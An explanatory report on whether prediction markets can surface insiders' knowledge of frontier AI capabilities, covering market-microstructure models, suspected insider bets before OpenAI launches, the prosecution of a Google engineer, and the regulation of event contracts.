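# Can prediction markets reveal what insiders know about frontier AI capabilities?

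## How a prediction market turns private knowledge into a price

A prediction market is an exchange for contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. When a contract that pays $1 sells for 30 cents, onlookers can read the price as a 30% chance of the event. Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that prices gather scattered, local knowledge better than any central planner could. In 2007, scholars including the Nobel laureates Kenneth Arrow and Daniel Kahneman argued that prediction markets could improve public and private decisions. An essay in Asterisk (2026), by a former chief technology officer of the forecasting site Metaculus, covers this history and what people now bet on. The two big exchanges, Polymarket and Kalshi, handle billions of dollars a month. Sports make up roughly 90% of Kalshi's volume, and sports, cryptocurrency prices and elections make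 up over 80% of Polymarket's.

A small part of the money in prediction markets is bet on artificial intelligence. The companies that build the most capable AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, find out what a new system can do before anyone else. A few hundred employees may know of a capability jump, a large advance in what an AI system can do, for days or months before the public hears of it. These employees are insiders, people whose job or other position of trust gives them material information that is not public. If some of them trade on what they know, prices should move before the announcement and give anyone watching a warning. Whether insiders find it worth trading, and how far prices move if they do, depends on who takes the other side of their bets.

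### Contracts, order books and polls

A prediction market might list a contract on whether a company will release a certain model by 31 March. If one trader offers 60 cents for Yes and another offers 40 cents for No, the offers add up to a dollar, so the exchange matches them, holds the dollar, and pays it to whoever turns out to be right. Polymarket says the first price in every new market arises this way. Kalshi, which the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission regulates, also collects the full stake from both sides in advance (Bartlett and O'Hara, 2026, *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*), so no trader there can default on a lost bet.

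Both exchanges run an order book, a list of all open offers to buy and sell. The bid is the highest price any buyer offers, the ask is the lowest price any seller will accept, and the spread is the gap between them. If the bid is 34 cents and the ask is 40, Polymarket displays the midpoint, 37, although nobody is offering to buy or sell at that price. When the spread exceeds 10 cents, the site instead shows the price of the last trade, which may be old. In a thin market, one with few traders or little money, the displayed probability can therefore come from a single old trade.

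Resolution is the decision, under the contract's written rules, on whether the event happened and who gets paid. Polymarket's *Markets & Events* glossary links each contract to UMA, an outside resolution service. Many contracts are bets on whether something will happen by a given date, and a set of these for the same event with different dates is a deadline ladder. If traders price the event at 10 cents by the end of January, 25 cents by the end of February and 45 cents by the end of March, they are giving it a 15% chance of happening in February and a 20% chance in March. *ForesightFlow* (Nechepurenko, 2026) found that the publicly documented cases of suspected insider trading on Polymarket systematically involve deadline contracts. Private knowledge is often about timing, and buying a cheap Yes on a near deadline is the natural way to bet on it.

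A prediction market also needs a market maker, who stands ready to trade when no other trader wants the other side. The market maker can be a person, a firm or an algorithm. According to Kalshi, big institutional firms account for only about 5% of matched bids, and more than 2,000 smaller makers supply the rest. An automated market maker uses a formula to quote a price at every moment and adjust it after each trade.

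Unlike both exchanges, Manifold has its users bet play money and lets them write their own questions. Metaculus runs forecasting polls, and it states in *Less Noise, More Truth* that it is not a prediction market because its forecasters buy no shares and stake no money. They enter probabilities, and the site publishes a median that, according to its user guide, gives more weight to recent forecasts. A forecast stays in the median until its owner changes or withdraws it. An employee who is sure of an outcome can bet as much money as she has on an exchange, but if she enters 99% on Metaculus as one of two hundred forecasters, she affects the median little more than a stranger who is guessing.

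### How an insider hides in the crowd

*Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) gives the standard account of how private information gets into a price. Its model has one insider, a group of market makers, and noise traders. The noise traders' orders carry no information about the outcome, and their losses fund the insider's profits.

The insider knows what the asset will be worth, v. Everyone else knows only that v has a mean of p₀ and a standard deviation of s. The noise traders together buy or sell a random number of shares, with mean zero and standard deviation n. The insider orders x shares without knowing what the noise traders will do. The market makers then see only the combined order and set the price at the value of v they expect given that total.

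Suppose the price rises by an amount λ for each extra share that people buy. This is the price impact, and the literature calls it Kyle's lambda. The insider expects a profit of (v − p₀ − λx) × x. Each additional share earns the gap between value and price but also raises the price of all the others, so the best order is x = (v − p₀) / 2λ. The market makers understand this reasoning and work out how much of a typical order comes from the insider. Only one λ makes the two sides' calculations agree:

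λ = ½ × s / n

Price impact is therefore s / (2n), where s is the standard deviation of value and n is the standard deviation of noise trading. On average, the price moves halfway from p₀ to the true value, and half the original variance remains. The insider's expected profit is ½ × s × n, so it is proportional to the noise.

A contract that trades at 50 cents and will pay either $0 or $1 has a standard deviation of 50 cents. In Kyle's model, if noise trading has a standard deviation of 10,000 shares, an insider who knows the answer is Yes buys 10,000 shares. On average, the price rises to 75 cents and she makes $2,500. If the standard deviation of noise trading is 1,000 shares instead, she buys 1,000 and makes $250, but the price still rises to 75 cents on average. These figures are a rough guide because Kyle assumes values follow a bell curve, while this contract has only two possible values.

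The price reveals exactly as much in the quiet market as in the busy one, provided she trades. But Kyle's insider pays no fees and doesn't risk losing her job or being prosecuted. For a real employee, $250 is unlikely to be worth the fees and those risks, and contracts on AI attract little trading. The Asterisk essay counts dozens of them, with about $25 million in total volume, whereas Bartlett and O'Hara report that Kalshi alone traded over $4.1 billion in February 2026.

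Kyle also lets the insider trade repeatedly before the truth comes out. She then splits her purchases into small pieces, so the price reflects her knowledge gradually. In the limit of continuous trading, the price incorporates her information at a constant rate and reflects all of it by the end, so half the original uncertainty remains at the halfway point. If an insider learns of a breakthrough a month before it becomes public, the price gives a strong signal only late in the month. She can wait because no one else knows. If a few hundred colleagues share the secret, each has a reason to buy before the others do, and the price should move sooner.

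### What the other side of the trade is afraid of

Market makers face adverse selection because the people most eager to trade with them often know more than they do. Glosten and Milgrom (1985), in *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market*, showed that adverse selection alone is enough to produce a bid-ask spread, even if the dealer has no costs and makes no profit. *Dynamic Adverse Selection and Liquidity* (2022) restates their model with a fixed share of informed traders, and the arithmetic is short when the model is applied to a yes/no contract.

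Suppose 10 of every 100 traders know the outcome and the other 90 buy or sell at random. If the event is going to happen, 55 of the 100 will buy (the 10 insiders and half of the rest), compared with 45 if it is not. A purchase therefore favors Yes by 55 to 45. A dealer who starts from even odds must ask 55 cents and, by the same logic, can bid only 45, so the spread in cents equals the percentage of informed traders. She moves her quotes after each trade. If the price starts at 5 cents, purchases must outnumber sales by about 30 to bring it to 95.

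The random traders in this calculation accept any price, which real people do not. Glosten and Milgrom let ordinary traders refuse a bad quote, and the market can then fail. If insiders are too numerous or know too much, no pair of prices lets the dealer break even, and she quotes a bid so low and an ask so high that nobody trades. The market then stays closed until the insiders leave or the news gets out some other way, because insiders who do not trade reveal nothing and the next dealer faces the same danger. This is discouraging for anyone who wants a warning, since trading may stop just when the secret is biggest. The missing quotes would be a faint signal, but they would not show whether Yes or No is more likely.

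Milgrom and Stokey (1982) concluded in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* that private information produces no trade if everyone already holds the position that suits them, agrees on how to interpret evidence, and reasons correctly about why others want to trade.

Their example shows why. A hidden number from 1 to 5 bears on some event. The event is likely if the number is 1 or 4, unlikely if it is 2 or 5, and has even odds if it is 3. One trader, Ann, learns only whether the number is "1 or 2", "3 or 4", or 5. Another, Ben, learns only whether it is 1, "2 or 3", or "4 or 5". The number is 3. Ann sees "3 or 4" and puts the chance of the event at two in three. Ben sees "2 or 3" and puts it at one in three. Each would be willing to bet a dollar against the other.

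But Ben would refuse if he knew the number was 1. So if Ann had seen "1 or 2", she would infer from his acceptance that it was 2, and she would refuse as well. By the same reasoning, Ben would refuse if he saw "4 or 5". Ann can conclude that if Ben accepts, the number must be 3, where the odds are even. She therefore has no advantage, and if she dislikes risk even slightly, she turns the bet down. The economist Milton Harris nicknamed this result the Groucho Marx theorem, after the comedian who said he would not join a club that would have him as a member.

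Anyone who sees a new, anonymous account offer $50,000 for Yes on an OpenAI release should have the same thought. Yet people do sell to such accounts. Bartlett and O'Hara point out that uninformed traders in shares are usually rebalancing a portfolio, but nobody buys event contracts for that reason. The uninformed traders in event contracts are people who mistake their opinion about the outcome for knowledge. On Kalshi they tend to overpay for Yes, while only about 31% of contracts on a single company or person settle Yes.

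In February 2026 Kalshi ran a contract on whether Jeff Bezos would attend the Super Bowl. His stepson mentioned the family's plans at a fraternity event, and fraternity brothers bought No. Their knowledge reached the price of Yes, which fell from roughly 70 cents to 30 over the week. The losses fell on optimistic buyers who didn't know the family's plans and bought 518,000 Yes contracts that paid nothing, so market makers still came out $29,274 ahead.

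A market maker can keep trading with informed buyers only if enough uninformed people trade too. If she sells Yes at 30 cents to someone who knows that the event will happen, she loses 70 cents. If she earns 5 cents on each contract she sells to anyone else, she loses money overall once more than one contract in fifteen goes to an informed buyer. Plenty of confident amateurs bet on a celebrity's Super Bowl plans, but few bet on an unannounced result inside an AI laboratory, since most of the public doesn't know that there is anything to bet on.

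### Paying for a secret directly

A sponsor can pay the insider if noise traders will not. Glosten and Milgrom noted that everyone might be better off if a dealer took losses on some trades and recovered them on others. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, designed a market maker whose sponsor accepts the loss outright. In *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (2003), he presented it as a solution to thin markets. It works as an ordinary market maker when many people trade and still pays for an honest estimate when only one person trades.

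The version in most common use is the logarithmic market scoring rule, which Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, sets out in full. The market always displays a probability, and anyone may change it. A trader who moves it from an old value to a new one receives, if the event happens,

b × ln(new / old)

and, if it does not happen, b × ln((1 − new) / (1 − old)). The sponsor chooses b, which sets how much money it takes to move the price. A negative result is a loss that the trader has to cover.

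Suppose b is $10,000 and the displayed probability is 5%. An insider who knows that the event will happen buys about 58,900 Yes shares at an average of 50 cents, which moves the probability to 95%. Each share pays a dollar when the event happens, so she earns $10,000 × ln(0.95 / 0.05), or about $29,400.

A trader who moves the price from 5% to 50% earns about $23,000 if she is right, and moving it from 50% to 95% earns her only $6,400 more. If she makes that second move and is wrong, she loses about $23,000 on it. A trader who is less than certain therefore maximises her expected profit by moving the price to her own estimate and stopping there. For a researcher who believes the chance is 80%, that profit is about $19,100.

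The sponsor's bill depends only on where the price starts and ends, however many people trade in between. If the price starts at 5%, the sponsor can lose at most about $30,000, which happens if the event occurs and the price has reached 100%. If the event has a 5% chance, the sponsor pays about $2,000 on average to learn the answer. The short essay *LMSR subsidy parameter is the price of information* (undated) concludes more generally that b is the price the sponsor pays per unit of information.

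A sponsor can therefore estimate what a secret will cost, because the subsidy has to exceed what the insider stands to lose by trading. Suppose an employee values the risk to her job and liberty at $300,000. She will not move the price from 5% to 95% unless b is at least about $102,000, and the sponsor has to be ready to lose a little over $300,000 if the event happens. A government that wants notice of a dangerous capability can easily afford that, but it is far more than hobbyists will put up. The same essay notes the drawback that the sponsor pays while everyone else reads the price for free.

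### Measuring a warning

Prices can be accurate on average and still be useless as warnings. Three quantities matter more for judging warnings. Lead time is how long before an event becomes public the price signals it. Recall is the share of real events that the market warned of, and precision is the share of warnings that the event then followed. All three depend on what counts as a signal, such as a price above 50%. Lowering that threshold catches more events but also produces more false alarms.

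Most contracts on dramatic events resolve No, so accuracy is a misleading measure of how well a market predicts them. In a hypothetical example, three markets each price the same 1,000 contracts on possible capability jumps, and 20 of those contracts resolve Yes.

| | Price stuck at 2% | Warns 30 times | Warns 60 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real events caught, of 20 | 0 | 15 | 18 |
| False alarms | 0 | 15 | 42 |
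| Accuracy | 98.0% | 98.0% | 95.6% |
| Recall | 0% | 75% | 90% |
| Precision | no warnings given | 50% | 30% |

The market that always forecasts a 2% chance produces no alarms, yet it ties for the best accuracy. It is also perfectly calibrated, because the events it forecasts happen 2% of the time. A safety agency that can easily check an alarm would prefer the market on the right, even though that market is the least accurate of the three.

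The Asterisk essay describes a Kalshi contract on whether Germany's COVID cases would exceed 35,000 in the last week of December 2021. It traded at 3% a week before the Omicron variant hit and resolved Yes. Contracts in that series averaged only $8,000 in volume. The essay concludes that today's exchanges monitor risks already in the news but do not detect new ones, because too few people bet on a story until it is big.

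Nechepurenko proposes a way to measure how much of a price move came ahead of the news. The score is the change in price from the market's opening to just before the first public report, divided by the whole change from opening to resolution. A contract that opens at 10 cents, stands at 55 cents just before the report and pays a dollar scores one half. In Nechepurenko's pilot study, the scores changed depending on which moment was chosen as the "first public report". A high score also did not by itself separate insiders from good guessers, because informed trading covers anyone who trades on better knowledge than the price reflects, including people who did careful public research.

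Deadline contracts need a further correction because their prices should fall as time passes without the event. If a contract with 30 days left trades at 30 cents, and the event has the same chance of happening each day until it occurs, the price should be about 16 cents after 15 days without the event. If the price has instead stayed flat at 30 cents, someone has been buying.

### What a market needs in order to warn of a capability jump

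Five conditions have to hold together.

1. **A suitable contract exists.** Somebody must have written a question that covers the advance before the advance became public. Polymarket and Kalshi do not let users create their own contracts, so an employee whose secret nobody has thought to ask about has nothing to buy.

2. **An insider trades.** A friend or relative who has heard the secret will do as well. The expected profit, which depends on noise traders or a subsidy, has to outweigh the chance of dismissal or prosecution.

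3. **The price moves.** The insider's orders must be large enough to stand out from the noise, and market makers must still be quoting prices when the orders arrive.

4. **Outsiders can read the move in time.** They need to tell it apart from ordinary fluctuation, and with enough lead time left to do something about it. A patient insider, who hides her trades for as long as she can, works against them.

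5. **A false signal is costly to fake.** Under Hanson's rule, with b at $10,000, someone who pushes the price from 5% to 95% on an event that never happens loses the same $29,400 that an honest insider would have earned. This deters a prankster. It may not deter a company, or a holder of its shares, with millions to gain from a rumour.

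## Bets placed before OpenAI's product launches

On 21 October 2025 OpenAI launched Atlas, a web browser with ChatGPT built in (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas*, 2025). In the 40 hours before the launch, 13 new wallets appeared on Polymarket and bet a total of $309,486 on it. Wallets are the cryptocurrency accounts from which Polymarket users trade, and they don't show their owners' names. The figures come from Unusual Whales, a financial data company, and were reported by Wired, whose report is summarised in Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*. If the wallets belonged to OpenAI employees or their friends, insiders did trade. How much other people could learn from the trades depends on how far and how early the price moved.

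### The browser price

The public already knew about OpenAI's browser, but not its launch date. In July 2025, 721 traders bet on whether OpenAI would launch one that month, according to Struct, a site that displays Polymarket's trading records. The main contract was on whether a public launch would happen by 31 October, and its total volume was $5.5 million, according to Accrue's *OpenAI browser by October 31?* A contract with a deadline of 24 October would have suited someone who knew the exact day, but Struct lists only 206 traders in it.

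The price record is incomplete and doesn't show where the price stood just before the new wallets started buying. Polyguana's *OpenAI browser in 2025?* gives three prices from a related contract with a year-end deadline. Yes cost 48.5 cents in late September, 71 cents a day before settlement and 99.95 cents an hour before. The last price reveals little, because OpenAI posted a teaser video on launch day ahead of its 1 p.m. Eastern event, as Wccftech's *OpenAI Threatens Google’s Chrome And Perplexity’s Comet By Launching An AI Browser* reported. The 71-cent price comes from within the 40-hour window, which began at about 9 p.m. on 19 October, so some of the new wallets may already have bought by then.

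Gizmodo's *Tracking Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Turning Into a Business* reports that a new wallet staked $40,000 on a launch by the end of October and made $7,000, so it paid about 85 cents per contract. The October contract should never cost more than the year-end one, because a browser that launches by October has also launched by December. If prices followed that rule, the wallet bought after the year-end contract had passed 71 cents, probably during the final day.

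An outsider watching these prices would have seen a launch go from an even bet in September to a strong favorite in the last day or two. The prices gave information about timing, but the new wallets contributed their part of it at most 40 hours before the launch. The wallet that placed the $40,000 bet was easier to notice than the price. Insider Finder, a tool that looks for suspicious Polymarket trades, posted the bet on X, where its followers could copy it.

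### GPT-5.2 and the trouble with leaks

The evidence is weaker for GPT-5.2, a language model whose release Fortune (2025) reported on 11 December. The Information found that a handful of Polymarket accounts had bet in the preceding week that OpenAI would release a new model by 13 December, and that four of them together made over $13,000.

By then the plan had leaked. On Friday 5 December The Verge reported that OpenAI intended to release GPT-5.2 on Tuesday the 9th. 9to5Mac repeated the date, and BGR's *ChatGPT's Big GPT-5.2 Upgrade Expected This Week* added that OpenAI might postpone. A reader who believed the leak and allowed a few days for delay would have bought the 13 December contract. According to Struct, the contract on a release by 9 December drew 1,184 traders and $737,000 in volume and resolved to No, so readers who bet on the leaked date lost their money.

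The prices around the four accounts' bets are unknown, and the lead time was a week at most. A $13,000 profit could have come from 26,000 contracts bought at 50 cents or 130,000 bought at 90 cents. Polymarket also had a contract for each possible release day, and Accrue's *What day will OpenAI next release a new frontier model?* lists $10.1 million in volume across them, $9.2 million of it on the 11 December contract. Polyguana dates that contract's settlement to the 16th, so an unknown share of the money may have come in after the release, when Yes was nearly certain to pay. The high volume is therefore not clear evidence that many traders knew the day in advance.

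Public leaks can move a price as far as suspected insiders did in October. In the week before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the contract on a release by 23 April rose from 64% to 93%. *Market Odds Surge for GPT-5.5 Release Amid Speculation and Leaks* (Miller, 2026) links the rise to a leak from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Value The Markets' *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.5* reports a jump from 61% to 86% shortly before the launch and mentions leaked benchmark results and hints from OpenAI staff.

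Such clues are common because developers prepare releases partly in the open. They test unreleased models under code names on public leaderboards, and the names of coming models appear in the code of apps and websites. Hobbyists search for both. In late August 2026, according to *GPT-6 Release Date Odds* (Hari, 2026), the tracker TestingCatalog and several accounts on X reported that OpenAI was widening its tests of a model labelled "mozaik-alpha-fdm". An unsourced rumor of a launch in the first week of September circulated with the report. OpenAI released its next model on 3 September, so anyone who trusted the rumor had five days' notice without needing a contact at the company.

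### How good is the Unusual Whales screen?

Unusual Whales examined bets on OpenAI made since March 2023 and flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets as probably based on inside knowledge. They include bets on the release dates of GPT-5 and of Sora, OpenAI's video generator. Another flagged bet was on Sam Altman's return as chief executive after OpenAI's board removed him in November 2023. The new wallet that placed it made more than $16,000 and then became inactive, according to VCPost's *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026).

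In the cases reported in the press, a wallet with little or no history makes a large bet shortly before an announcement, sometimes alongside similar wallets. Neither Gizmodo nor VCPost gives the cut-offs, such as the maximum wallet age or minimum bet size.

Nobody knows how often the screen flags an innocent trader. Finding out would require knowing who owns the wallets, but Dubach notes in *The Absolute Insider Mess of Prediction Markets* that Polymarket's international site does not verify identities. The press reports also don't give the number of losing bets that fit the same pattern. That number matters because a screen that keeps only winners can flag traders who were just lucky. If 154 newcomers with no inside knowledge each bought one contract at 50 cents, about 77 would win, and such a screen would flag all of them.

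Gizmodo reports that about 85% of the trades that Insider Finder's creator flagged and posted on X won. That success rate is hard to interpret without the trades' prices, because the winners could be insiders or just people who buy favorites. A trade at 85 cents should win about 85% of the time even if the buyer knows nothing special, and the $40,000 browser bet was made at about that price. The same success rate would be impressive for trades at 50 cents.

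Repeated success is better evidence than one win. According to Dubach, Compound AI, a company whose software searches Polymarket's records, found accounts that were "oddly good" at predicting OpenAI's launch dates, and at least one traded only OpenAI events. But luck can also produce streaks. If each of the 1,184 people who traded the 9 December contract guessed on five even-odds questions, about 37 would get all five right.

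The number of wallets also doesn't show how many insiders were trading. One person can open 13 wallets, and other traders copy bets that look informed. ACDC's *Prediction market traders mimic potential military insiders, threatening operational security* describes large traders and bots copying positions that suspected insiders had taken first in military markets. A copycat with a fresh wallet could be mistaken for another insider. This matters a great deal for judging how many employees are willing to trade, but less for someone who only wants a warning, since a copied bet still pushes the price in the same direction as the original.

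There is one confirmed case of an OpenAI insider trading on prediction markets. In February 2026 news broke that the company had dismissed an employee for using confidential information to make such trades. AInauten's *OpenAI Fires Employee for Prediction Market Trades* reports that a company spokesperson confirmed the dismissal and that Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, had told the staff. Gizmodo quotes the company's rule as forbidding "using confidential OpenAI information for personal gain, including in prediction markets". It names neither the employee nor the contracts, so it is unclear whether any of the 77 flagged positions belonged to that person. The case also shows that an employee can lose a well-paid job over such bets, apart from any legal liability.

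### Knowing the date without knowing the capability

A trader can know when OpenAI will launch a product, or what a model will be called, without knowing how capable its models are. Someone who learned on 20 October that OpenAI would release a browser the next day knew nothing more about how capable its models were. The best-recorded price move before any OpenAI launch was in a bet on a model's name.

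In the summer of 2026, Kalshi offered two sets of contracts, each with a series of deadlines, on when OpenAI would release a model it was then calling Astra. Contracts in the first set paid if OpenAI released the model under any name by the deadline. Those in the second paid only if the model was "called GPT-6 or greater", so the price gap between the two sets almost entirely reflected bets on the name. On 1 September, OpenAI wrote that Astra would be available soon.

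| Eastern Time | "GPT-6" before 1 October | Astra before 18 September |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September, evening | 42–49¢ | 82¢ |
| 2 September, 11 a.m. | 19¢ | 93¢ or more |
| 2 September, 3 p.m. | 87–89¢ | 97–98¢ |

Most of the rebound in the GPT-6 price happened in ten minutes, just before 12:30 p.m. OpenAI published nothing that day, and Hari found no source for the name. The buyers turned out to be right the next day, when the company launched the model as GPT-6 Astra (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*).

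Hari had also shown six AI models the contract rules and the public record, without any prices. Their median estimate was a 39% chance that OpenAI's model would be called GPT-6, compared with about 89% in the market. If 39% was a fair reading of the public evidence, some buyers probably knew more, through a colleague or a leak that Hari missed. Nobody has identified them. The price was also unreliable in the hours before. It had climbed to 61 cents overnight and then collapsed, so an outsider who checked at 11 a.m. would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

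OpenAI had already told outsiders what Astra could do. By Hari's account, the company announced on 1 August that a version used inside OpenAI had produced computer-checkable results on ten long-unsolved mathematics problems. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its safety framework. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in several well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without human help. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra met the threshold. The first of these posts came a month before the GPT-6 price jumped.

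A dangerous capability can even lower the price of a contract on a model's release. OpenAI slowed the release of Astra because of the cyber risk. In July, traders gave GPT-6 about a 78% chance of release by 30 September, and on 19 August they gave Astra about a 72% chance by the same date, according to 商傳媒's *OpenAI新AI模型數週內問世* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. The drop was small and may have had other causes. But an employee who learned early how capable the model was could reasonably have bet on a delay, and outsiders would have read the falling price as a sign of slow progress.

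The contracts on Claude Mythos, the name Anthropic gives to its most capable models, show that a release contract can be only loosely tied to capability. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and gave Claude Mythos 5 only to approved organisations. It did much the same with version 5.1 in September, describing Fable 5.1 as the same underlying model as Mythos 5.1 with added safeguards. *Anthropic Mythos Release Date Odds* (Hari, 2026) explains that one Kalshi contract required a public release of "a model called Mythos", so four of its deadlines settled No. Another Kalshi contract also accepted the name Fable, and it paid Yes on the day of the 5.1 release. Struct shows Polymarket's contract on a Mythos release by 9 June at 100% Yes. An employee who knew everything about the model's abilities could still have lost money by misjudging which names a contract accepted.

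Apart from the larger markets on which company has the best model, some 2026 contracts depended on a model's capabilities. There are no known cases of suspected insider bets on these contracts. Polymarket ran one on whether Astra would debut with a score of at least 40% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions. Yes stood at 79 cents after only $822 of trading, according to Orrery's *The market moved*. If all of that money had bought Yes at 79 cents and Astra had scored at least 40%, the buyers would have made about $220 in total. Contracts on the Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes, attracted more money. Struct shows $189,000 in volume on whether the next Mythos model would debut there at 1540 or higher, and that contract ended at No.

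Even a busy contract of this kind covers only models that the public can see. Struct's *Claude Mythos* reproduces the rules of a contract on Mythos's coding score, which is taken from the Arena after the model first appears there. The contract resolves No if there is no qualifying release by the end of 2026. An employee who knew of a remarkable model that Anthropic didn't plan to release would have had to bet No to profit, and her trades would have lowered the price of Yes despite the model's ability.

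## The Google engineer's prosecution and what an insider risks

An employee who bets on company secrets risks prosecution as well as dismissal. On 27 May 2026 US prosecutors charged Michele Spagnuolo, a software engineer at Google, with using confidential search data to make about $1.2 million on Polymarket. According to *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026), a summary by the law firm Debevoise, this was the first prediction-market insider-trading case against an employee of a listed company. The data had nothing to do with AI, but a researcher who traded on an AI company's secrets would face the same laws.

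### The charges against "AlphaRaccoon"

Every December, Google publishes Year in Search, its rankings of the year's top searches. In 2025, Polymarket listed contracts on who would be the most searched person and who would make the top five. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges in *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* that Spagnuolo looked at the unpublished data in an internal tool with a red "Google Confidential" banner, then traded under the name AlphaRaccoon. He allegedly risked $2,754,092 between 15 October and 4 December. Debevoise adds that the bets covered 25 outcomes. One was that the singer D4vd would come first, according to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026).

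If every bet won, the account paid an average of about 70 cents for each dollar it collected. Much of the money therefore probably went on outcomes that other traders already thought likely, such as bets against celebrities who had little chance. The trading began 50 days before Google published the rankings, compared with 40 hours in the browser case. Yet *Google Engineer Charged In Polymarket Insider Trading Case* (Edelstein, 2026) describes public suspicion arising in December, once the account had cleared more than $1 million. A search for new wallets would also have missed AlphaRaccoon, because the account dated from May 2024.

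Prosecutors say Spagnuolo then tried to hide the money. The account moved about 5.045 million USDC.e, a cryptocurrency worth a dollar a unit, to another wallet, and some of it then went to a service that conceals wallet addresses. The first transfer was about $1.1 million more than the alleged stakes and profit combined, so the account also held money from elsewhere, possibly other winnings or deposits.

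The three charges are commodities fraud, with a maximum sentence of 10 years, and wire fraud and money laundering, with maximums of 20 years each. In a parallel civil suit, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) wants Spagnuolo to give up the profits, pay penalties and stop trading in the markets it regulates.

No court has found that any of this happened. US authorities arrested Spagnuolo in New York, and Boing Boing's *Google employee charged with fraud after winning $1.2m on Polymarket* (2026) relays an ABC News report that he posted a $2.25 million bond. Google put him on leave. In the latest reported step in the case, his lawyers asked the court on 2 September to dismiss the charges. According to Wired, they argue that US commodities law does not cover the bets, but they do not flatly deny that he profited from internal information.

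People online also credited AlphaRaccoon with winning a bet on the launch window of Gemini 3, the language model that Google released on 18 November 2025. The evidence that this was an insider bet is weak. The charges cover trades from before and after that launch, but neither the prosecutors' announcement nor Debevoise's summary of the two complaints mentions Gemini. Even a win would not prove much, because public clues often reveal release dates. The claim should not count as a second example of an AI company's employee betting on a model.

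### How commodities law covers a bet on a secret

Most insider-trading law concerns securities such as shares. It covers corporate insiders who trade in breach of a duty to the company's shareholders, and people who trade on information in breach of a duty to its source, which is called misappropriation. The law professors Mitts and Ofir explain in *From Iran to Taylor Swift* that both kinds of case require a trade in securities, and most event contracts probably are not securities.

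Prosecutors therefore use the Commodity Exchange Act, which governs futures and similar contracts, and the CFTC's Rule 180.1, which the agency modelled on the main rule against securities fraud. Rule 180.1 lets people trade on better knowledge than others have, but forbids them to trade on material non-public information, or tip off someone else, in breach of an existing duty of trust and confidence. A researcher who has signed a confidentiality agreement owes such a duty, but a hobbyist who finds a model's name in an app's code does not, nor does a stranger who overhears two researchers on a train. An AI company might be free to bet on its own secret, since it would not be breaching anyone's confidence, although an exchange could still forbid it.

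Spagnuolo's lawyers make three arguments, each of which would matter to an AI employee. The first is that his bets were not swaps, the type of contract prosecutors rely on to apply the Act. In the prosecution of a soldier over bets on the capture of Venezuela's president, the government argued that a swap includes any contract that pays on an event "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence". Spagnuolo's lawyers respond that a definition broad enough to include bets on the most searched celebrity would also cover a charity raffle.

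The judge in the soldier's case refused to dismiss it. Inquisitr's *Soldier Gannon Van Dyke goes on trial accused of winning $400,000* (2026) reports that she left the swap question for the trial, which began with jury selection on 7 December, and that the answer could decide three of the five charges. Other courts disagree about whether Kalshi's sports contracts are swaps, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *SDNY Rejects Bid To Block States From Regulating Prediction Markets*. Kalshi has won against state regulators in one federal appeals court and lost in another. However courts rule on sports contracts, a new OpenAI model has obvious commercial consequences, so a contract on its release would be easier to classify as a swap than a contract on celebrities would be.

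The second argument is that US law does not cover Spagnuolo's trades. He is an Italian who lived in Zurich and traded on Polymarket's international site, which a company based in Panama nominally runs. If the court agrees, researchers in London or Zurich would have less to fear from American prosecutors. If it disagrees, living abroad would protect them from arrest only until they travelled.

Finally, the lawyers say the search data had no commercial value to Google. This matters for the wire fraud charge, which requires a scheme to obtain money or property, whether or not the bets were swaps. Mitts and Ofir expected this requirement to be hard to meet in cases about military plans or private life. Prosecutors claim that an early leak of the rankings would have reduced the attention and advertising Google received. They would not have this difficulty with an unreleased AI model, which is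 among a developer's most valuable secrets.

Until 2026 hardly anybody had tested these laws on prediction markets. In February the CFTC issued an advisory saying that two traders disciplined by an exchange, a video editor for the YouTube star MrBeast and a political candidate, had "potentially" violated Rule 180.1. In June it proposed considering how open a contract is to misuse of non-public information when deciding whether to prohibit that contract. Macey and Enriques (2026), in *Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities*, count at least eight bills in Congress. Two of them, both called the Public Integrity in Financial Prediction Markets Act, would bar federal officials and staff from trading on non-public information. Neither targets AI companies' employees, and Mitts and Ofir doubt that the House version would have deterred any of the suspicious trades they studied, including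 those on OpenAI's browser.

### What exchanges and employers forbid

According to Macey and Enriques, both big exchanges changed their rules in early 2026 to bar people from trading contracts tied to their employers. This is stricter than Rule 180.1, because even an OpenAI accountant who knows nothing about the next model may not bet on it.

The exchanges differ more in what they can enforce. Kalshi is a registered US exchange and has to monitor its markets for fraud. Polymarket can't easily tell that an anonymous wallet on its international site belongs to an OpenAI employee. Mitts and Ofir point out that this gives insiders a reason to prefer Polymarket. They wrote before the two criminal cases, which both involve Polymarket accounts and make it look less safe for insiders. Polymarket said it flagged the soldier's trades to the authorities, and ABC News' *Jury selection starts in trial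 of soldier who placed Polymarket bets* (2026) reports that the company has increased its monitoring since his arrest.

Among AI companies, OpenAI has the clearest known rule, because the rule mentions prediction markets by name. Google relied on general confidentiality and ethics policies, and prosecutors say Spagnuolo had certified that he understood them. Debevoise advises companies to mention event contracts explicitly and to include product launches and platform rankings in their definition of confidential information.

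Its advice on access logs may matter more to an insider. The case against Spagnuolo relies heavily on showing that he opened internal data before he traded. An AI company that records who opens each evaluation report could check those records after a suspicious bet, though they would not show who had only heard the result over lunch.

### A researcher's odds

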